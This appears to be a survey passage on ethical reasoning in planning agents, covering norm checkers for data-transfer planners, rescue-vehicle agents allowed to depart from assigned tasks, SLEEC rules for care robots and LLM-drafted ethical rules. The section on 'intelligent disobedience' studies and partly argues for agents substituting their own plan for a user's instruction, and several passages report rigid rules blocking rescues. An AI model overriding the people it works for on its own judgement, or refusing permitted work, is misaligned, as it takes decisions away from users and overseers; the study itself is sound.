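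*A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner* (Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) puts the criteria in a strict order, from technical safety, data sensitivity and bias down to efficiency, regulatory protection and the amount of data used. It also tries to reduce communication, since the checkers might run on servers in different countries. In the default mode, the checkers query the planner for each fact they need, and the planner calls them again after every action. In subscription mode, each checker keeps its own copy of the facts that affect its norms, and after a successful action the planner calls the checkers again only if one of those facts has changed.

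The group compared the modes in eight scenarios, including these four:

| Scenario | Interactions, default | Interactions, subscription | Seconds, default | Seconds, subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 16,916 | 25 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| A server fails | 46,038 | 35 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| A server becomes less safe | 32,760 | 43 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| A user withdraws two permissions | 92,655 | 73 | 86.0 | 49.7 |

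On average, subscription mode took 48% of the default mode's computing time. All the programs ran on one laptop, so the times exclude network delays, which would slow the default mode more. Skipping a check is safe only if the subscription includes every fact that could affect the verdict.

The ethical checker receives at most 16 legal plans, which the planner selects by cost. Using a busy server costs ten times as much as using a quiet one. If the safest servers are busy, plans that use them may never reach the checker, even though the checker ranks safety first and efficiency fourth. Hayashi and colleagues acknowledge that the planner may need to select plans from several points of view, or consult the checkers while it is still planning.

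One of their scenarios also has an odd result. When a user forbids one item of data from leaving the EU, the planner switches to a different set of data. According to the paper's table of personal data, the new set contains two sensitive items, while the old set contained only one. Another permitted set also contained only one, so the checker should have ranked it higher than the chosen set if the routes were equally safe. The group changed some parameters between scenarios, which may explain the choice.

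These legal checkers apply rules that people wrote by hand. *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh, 2025) instead used a language model to judge 200 cases under a Japanese privacy law. A single instance of GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model, was right in 51% of cases, and a version that divided the work among four instances was right in 72%. Both flagged every clear violation, but the single instance correctly classified only 16% of the clearly lawful cases, compared with 90% for the group of four. A planner that relied on the single instance would rarely break the law, but it would reject most of its lawful plans. The group of four took 9.3 seconds per case, so checking 16 plans of five actions each would take over 12 minutes.

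### One norm, encoded in two ways

Hayashi and his co-authors make every law a hard constraint and every ethical norm a soft one. In *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, Jones and Wray encode a single norm both ways to compare the results. A simulated robot patrolling the edge of a warehouse must cover a set share of the border squares within a limited number of moves, and it should not enter a square that a person occupies.

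In the deontological version, the search treats such a square as a wall. In the utilitarian version, entering the square adds a penalty c. The utilitarian robot takes an easy detour around people only if c is above 4, and a long one only if c is above 8. The deontological robot always takes the detour if it can, which makes the long patrol 30 moves. If the limit is 29, it finds no acceptable plan and stays where it is, while the utilitarian robot walks through someone's space and completes the patrol.

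The ban can also reduce computation. In the easy layout, the deontological robot needed fewer reasoning steps on average than a utilitarian robot with c = 9 (5,055 compared with 5,915) because its search ignored every route through a person.

Jones and Wray then let the robot revise its planning problem. If no plan satisfies the ban, the robot is allowed to disturb one person, so its aim changes from disturbing nobody on its patrol to disturbing as few people as necessary. Completing the patrol therefore takes strict priority over following the norm, which takes priority over keeping the route short.

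The correction for the utilitarian robot is less general. The robot plans again with c = 5 if its plan disturbs someone, c is 4 or less, and it has moves to spare. The threshold of 4 comes from the layout of the easy test room and would be different in another room.

### Agents that may leave their assigned task

If no acceptable plan fits the user's instructions, the agent may have to depart from them. In *R-HTN*, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues give simulated aircraft a directive to avoid hazard zones that move during the flight. One version of the agent stops when it violates a directive and waits for a new command. Another replaces the move that breaks the directive with the safe move that brings it closest to its destination. The zones never surround an aircraft in these tests, so it always has a safe move available.

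Later in 2026, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, turned to conflicts between obligations. A rescue vehicle moves on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with five victims and five hazard zones, each four squares by four. The user assigns it one victim, whom it must pick up within 45 time units and then take to a safe haven. It can carry two people. Five agents use the same HTN methods and differ only in when they may change the plan:

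| Agent | Avoids hazards | Makes extra rescues | Assigned rescue, hazards cost time | Assigned rescue, hazards cost no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | Never | 0.726 | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | No | If utility rises | Lowest of the five | 0.633 |
| Deontic | Yes | Never | 0.813 | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | If utility rises and the norm allows it | Relatively low | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | Yes | As above, if the assigned rescue stays possible | 0.812 | 0.811 |

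Each agent faced the same 1,000 random scenarios with and without a time penalty for entering hazard squares. With the penalty, entering a hazard square took six time units instead of one, and the deontic agent completed more assigned rescues than the amoral one. Going around these squares often saved time, so this result doesn't show that an agent can obey norms without doing worse at its task. Without the penalty, the amoral agent saved every assigned victim and the deontic agent failed to save 189 of them.

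The amoral agent scores perfectly because the map is small. No two squares are more than 38 moves apart, so a vehicle that drives straight to the victim always arrives within 45 units. The deontic agent probably fails because it will not enter hazard zones. These zones cover up to 80 of the 400 squares, or 20% of the map, which is close to the agent's failure rate of 18.9%. If the scenarios place victims at random, most of those it failed to save were probably inside a hazard zone. Real rescue teams have reason to stay out of a burning building, because a dead rescuer cannot help anyone. In the condition without a time penalty, however, entering a hazard zone does no harm, so the rule against it prevents rescues without protecting anyone.

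Muñoz-Avila and colleagues emphasise the difference between the utilitarian-deontic and dutiful agents. Both avoid hazards and make extra rescues, but before an extra rescue the dutiful agent checks that it can still reach its assigned victim in time. Without the time penalty, the dutiful agent completed far more assigned rescues than the utilitarian-deontic agent and saved more people overall, an average of 1.540 compared with 1.361. They conclude that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral behaviour that combining utility with norms does not provide.

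The experiment does not isolate commitment, though. The dutiful agent may make only one extra rescue per mission, a limit that the utilitarian-deontic agent doesn't have, so part of the difference could come from the limit. The way the agents calculate utility matters even more:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

An agent compares U now with U just after it has picked up the extra victim. Collecting someone five clear squares away adds 50 − 5 = 45, so the agent makes the detour unless somebody's deadline expires on the way. If the detour causes the assigned victim to die ten units later, the calculation omits that death. A utilitarian agent that counted later deaths would often make the same check as the dutiful agent. This suggests that the dutiful agent scored higher partly because it looked further ahead. A clearer test would include cases where abandoning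 the assigned victim saves two other people, because a far-sighted utilitarian agent and a dutiful one would disagree in those cases.

The study also covers only one simple simulated world. Its repair rules refer directly to victims, hazard zones and movement, so a designer would have to write new ones for a hospital robot or a data planner. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues acknowledge this and leave tests in other domains to future work.

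### Should an agent depart from its instructions?

The best argument for allowing it is that users give instructions before they know everything that will happen. Someone who sends a vehicle to rescue John may not know that it will pass Max on the way, and would probably want it to stop for Max if there is time. A user may also be overloaded, or an opponent may have distracted them on purpose. Researchers who study "intelligent disobedience" argue that an assistant should refuse or change a command that would cause harm or defeat the user's own purpose, much as a guide dog refuses to step into traffic.

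However, the user may know something the agent does not. Another vehicle may already be on its way to the second victim, or John may be the only person who knows where the others are. Teams also depend on members doing the jobs they have accepted, and an agent that stops for anyone in apparent need is easy to divert with a false report. The agent's moral reasoning may also be poor. Without the time penalty, the utilitarian agent lost 367 assigned victims whom an obedient vehicle would have saved.

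These objections apply less to an agent that stops and asks than to one that substitutes its own plan. Stopping leaves the decision with a person, but it takes time, and an overloaded user may not reply. A data planner can usually tolerate that delay, but a rescue vehicle often can't. When there is no time to ask, the dutiful agent's rule is a reasonable compromise because the user still gets the rescue they asked for, provided the agent has estimated the remaining time correctly.

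That rule does not help when the instruction itself is wrong, because an agent that protects its assigned task would also protect a harmful one. Every assignment in the rescue study is to save someone's life, so the study does not test orders to do harm, the case in which disobedience is easiest to justify.

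## Using language models to write ethical rules for planners, 2024 to 2026

Like the rescue vehicle, nearly all the systems described so far need new rules for each new setting. Someone has to list an aircraft's ethical concerns for each phase of flight, give every fact a moral value, or decide which data transfers are unethical.

In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues show how much work a single norm can take. In their example, passengers on public transport must have a valid ticket or pay a fine. To add this norm to an agent written in Jason, the programmer first splits it into five parts: whom it applies to, whether it is a requirement or a prohibition, what it requires or forbids, when it applies, and what happens if it is broken. These parts produce three new plans, which are to buy a ticket, to travel without one, and to do nothing because the norm does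 not apply. The programmer then links them to the agent's existing plan for taking the train, at a point that depends on whether tickets are sold online or only at the station. Each option also needs labels for features such as its cost or a loss of reputation, and the agent needs preferences among those features. The agent can then decide to buy a ticket, risk the fine or drive to work instead. A norm against phoning on the train would need its own plans, links and labels.

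### Rules that experts write

In 2022, Townsend and colleagues proposed a procedure for lawyers, ethicists and other experts to write rules for robots in ordinary English. They called these SLEEC rules, for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". The experts choose general principles, list what the robot can do and draft a rule. They then look for conflicts and revise the rule until none remain.

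The main example is a robot in a nursing home. If the user asks it to open the curtains, it should open them. If the user is undressed, it should instead leave them closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate such rules into logic. Their main difficulty is the word "unless". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that she stays away if she is in Rome. But a speaker could add, without contradiction, that she might then attend remotely. Troquard and colleagues therefore read "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", and leave it to the words after "in which case" to settle what happens if B is true. The curtain rule becomes:

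```
asked ∧ dressed                   → open
asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed    → keep_closed ∧ explain
asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed     → open
```

The robot's sensors supply the values on the left, and a solver computes which obligations follow. A planner can then use an obligation such as `open` as its goal. Determining whether an obligation follows from a set of rules is co-NP-complete, though this hardly matters for a rule with three conditions.

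The translation leaves some decisions to the modeller. It treats `open` and `keep_closed` as unrelated variables. If another rule required open curtains every morning, a solver would derive that the robot must both open the curtains and keep them closed, and would report no conflict unless the modeller had added that the two exclude each other. Missing information is another difficulty. Troquard and colleagues also write the rule as a logic program, in which `not dressed` is true whenever the program cannot derive that the user is dressed. A robot with no information about whether the user is dressed therefore keeps the curtains closed, which protects privacy. But under the same convention, it treats a user as calm when it has no information about distress.

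Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, point out that few researchers have put SLEEC rules into running robots. In their design, each exception has its own version of the robot's behaviour. One component monitors the circumstances and switches to the version that applies, but developers still have to write every version.

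Their version of the curtain rule adds a warning before the robot opens the curtains for a distressed user. Their description and their formula give different results for a user who is distressed but dressed. According to the description, the last exception whose condition holds takes effect, so the robot gives the warning. The formula also requires the conditions of all earlier exceptions to hold, so the robot opens the curtains without a warning. The formula matches the 2024 translation and makes more sense here, because a dressed user doesn't need the warning.

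### Finding conflicts between rules

Language models first helped experts check rules they had already written. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to find relations between a robot's capabilities that experts take for granted. For example, one rule might require a care robot to call an ambulance after a fall, while another forbids it to contact anyone outside the home. A checking program finds the conflict only if its input states that calling an ambulance involves contacting someone outside.

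*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to explain conflicts between rules. In one example, a rule requires a robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a fall, while another forbids the call if the emergency level is low. The existing model checker reports this conflict as a list of events (a fall, a low emergency level and a series of clock ticks) that few lawyers or ethicists could interpret. Given the rules, the checker's output and a description of the robot, the language model describes the conflict in plain English and suggests two ways to resolve it.

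Kleijwegt and colleagues tested the tool with two small groups of experts in fields such as law and ethics. Each group had 25 minutes to repair a set of four rules. Both groups resolved all the conflicts with the language model, one group in half the time. Without it, both ran out of time after resolving half the conflicts. Each group used the language model first and then worked by hand on rules for a different robot, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison.

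The groups succeeded when the checker found no more conflicts. Deleting either rule about falls would achieve that, and the tool can suggest removing a rule as a repair. The rules would then be consistent, but the robot might leave someone on the floor. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes another tool for writing and debugging these rules, which also starts from rules that people supply. It is built from components that its developers had tried out in nine case studies.

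### From a principle to a plan

Zhong, Song and Pagnucco instead have a language model write the first draft. They introduced the method in *Generation of Ethical Rules Using Large Language Models* (2026) and built it into Principles2Plan, a prototype that takes the user through four pages:

1. *Input.* The user uploads the PDDL files for a planning task, describes the initial state and any assumptions, and enters principles such as privacy or beneficence. The user also chooses a language model.
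2. *Rules.* The model proposes ethical rules in English and gives a reason for each. The user can add, delete or change rules, and sets the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5.
3. *Code.* The model writes the rules in PDDL-Ethical, Jedwabny's extension of PDDL. The user checks this code against the rules, and a program translates it into ordinary PDDL with action costs.
4. *Plans.* A standard planner, Fast Downward, solves the task with and without the rules, and the tool shows the two plans side by side.

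The prototype comes with example tasks about autonomous vehicles, elderly care and firefighting. The nursing-home case could also serve as an input. Suppose the goal is to have the curtains open, the resident is undressed, and the robot can help the resident into a dressing gown. Given the principle of privacy, the model might propose this rule:

when the robot performs `open_curtains` and the resident is undressed, the plan acquires *exposure*.

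The person using the tool keeps the rule and gives exposure an importance of 4. Suppose the translation turns this into an extra cost of 10, and each action costs 1:

| Plan | Cost without the rule | Cost with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| `open_curtains` | 1 | 11 |
| `help_into_gown`, `open_curtains` | 2 | 2 |

With the rule, the robot helps the resident into the gown before opening the curtains, instead of opening them at once. The SLEEC rule would have made the robot refuse, but the planner finds a way to provide both daylight and privacy without anyone having to specify it in advance.

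The planner can also find solutions that nobody wants. If the resident doesn't want help with dressing, the robot will help anyway, unless another rule penalizes ignoring the resident's wishes. If there is no gown, the robot will open the curtains on an undressed resident, because the rules only penalize exposure. An absolute ban would need a hard constraint. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Favier and co-authors in which a language model expresses a user's constraints in PDDL3, but that system is not specifically for ethics.

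Principles2Plan leaves the planning to an ordinary planner, which guarantees that the plan is valid. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gives reason for caution about language models that plan alone. The best configuration solved 78% of solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan in advance, but success fell to 40% at most when the systems acted step by step. The systems recognised unsolvable tasks in under 10% of episodes, which matters for ethical planning because strict rules can leave an agent with no acceptable plan. However, the models tested included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is much less capable than the Gemini 3.1 Pro that Corrêa and colleagues tested.

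The prototype requires its users to read PDDL and PDDL-Ethical, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that most of the intended users, such as experts on elderly care, probably can't. Comparing the plans helps a little. If the generated code left out the condition about being undressed, opening the curtains would incur the extra cost in every case. Helping with the gown would then only make the plan longer, so both columns would show the same plan, and a user might realise that the rule had no effect. But the comparison covers only one task, so a user could still miss an error that would matter in another.

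### What the test results measure

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on nine scenarios in three domains, using the language model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The generated rules had an average similarity of 0.82 to reference rules, measured with Sentence-BERT, which converts sentences with related meanings into similar lists of numbers. The model wrote usable code in 82.2% of cases, though some of it needed small manual corrections. Zhong and colleagues consider these results promising but "not exceptional".

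Principles2Plan lets the user choose among language models, but the published figures are only for DeepSeek's model. Much stronger models are now available and would probably write usable code more often. Neither figure shows whether their rules would also be morally better.

The similarity score compares wording and subject matter. "Open the curtains if the resident is undressed" and "Do not open the curtains if the resident is undressed" share almost all their words, so they may get a high similarity score although they require opposite actions. A good rule unlike any in the reference set could get a low score. Because the reference rules are the standard, an exact copy of a bad one would get full marks. The figure for code is also limited, because a program can carry out a harmful rule without any errors.

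Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan write in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* that machine ethics has no agreed standards for evaluating and comparing ethical reasoning in machines. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. Most of the evaluations in these papers measure whether a model agrees with human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios, which may not show how well it would reason in real use.

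A more informative test of Principles2Plan would examine the plans. Experts could choose situations in which they agree on the right course of action and check whether the planner follows it, first with the model's original rules and then with the rules as edited by a user. Testing the edited rules is important because the method relies on users to catch the model's mistakes, and the paper on the prototype reports no user study. Users may accept a bad rule because the model's explanation sounds reasonable. Even a careful reader can miss what several acceptable rules imply together, as the developers of the smart home did when their system would not turn on the lights during a fire.

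### Language models in BDI agents

Researchers have also begun to combine language models with BDI agents that deal with norms or human intentions. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) describes agents that use a language model alongside separate modules for beliefs, desires, intentions and memory. The developers have built the core of the system. They plan to test whether a group of norm-aware agents does better than a single agent, and to have professional programmers work with the agents on tasks such as code review.

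The May 2026 *Programme* of EMAS, a workshop on engineering multi-agent systems, includes early results from Andrei Ciortea and Stephen Cranefield. Their agent controls the heating in a home and wastes energy by heating a room while its window is tilted open. When this happens, the agent has to explain its behaviour in ordinary language. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, evaluates the explanation, gives feedback and revises the agent's skills. In 90% of cases, the agent learned to check the window and close it before heating the room.

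In a second version, a person had left the window open so that a bird could fly out, and nobody had written a rule for this situation in advance. The person could explain the reason, and the agent had to learn to stop or delay the heating without closing the window. It did so in 80% of the cases that Ciortea and Cranefield call prescriptive, and in 40% of those that required it to correct its behaviour. It also learned in only 40% of cases to turn the heating back on after the person closed the window. Respecting the person's reason was therefore harder to learn than saving energy, at least in this small experiment.

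Using a language model this way makes verification harder. In Principles2Plan, the model finishes writing the rules before the planner starts, so people can inspect and test them first. The heating agent's skills can change while it is in service, so a check it passed last week may no longer apply. After each revision, the developers could rerun standard scenarios, as Dennis and Fisher suggest, and include the one with the bird.
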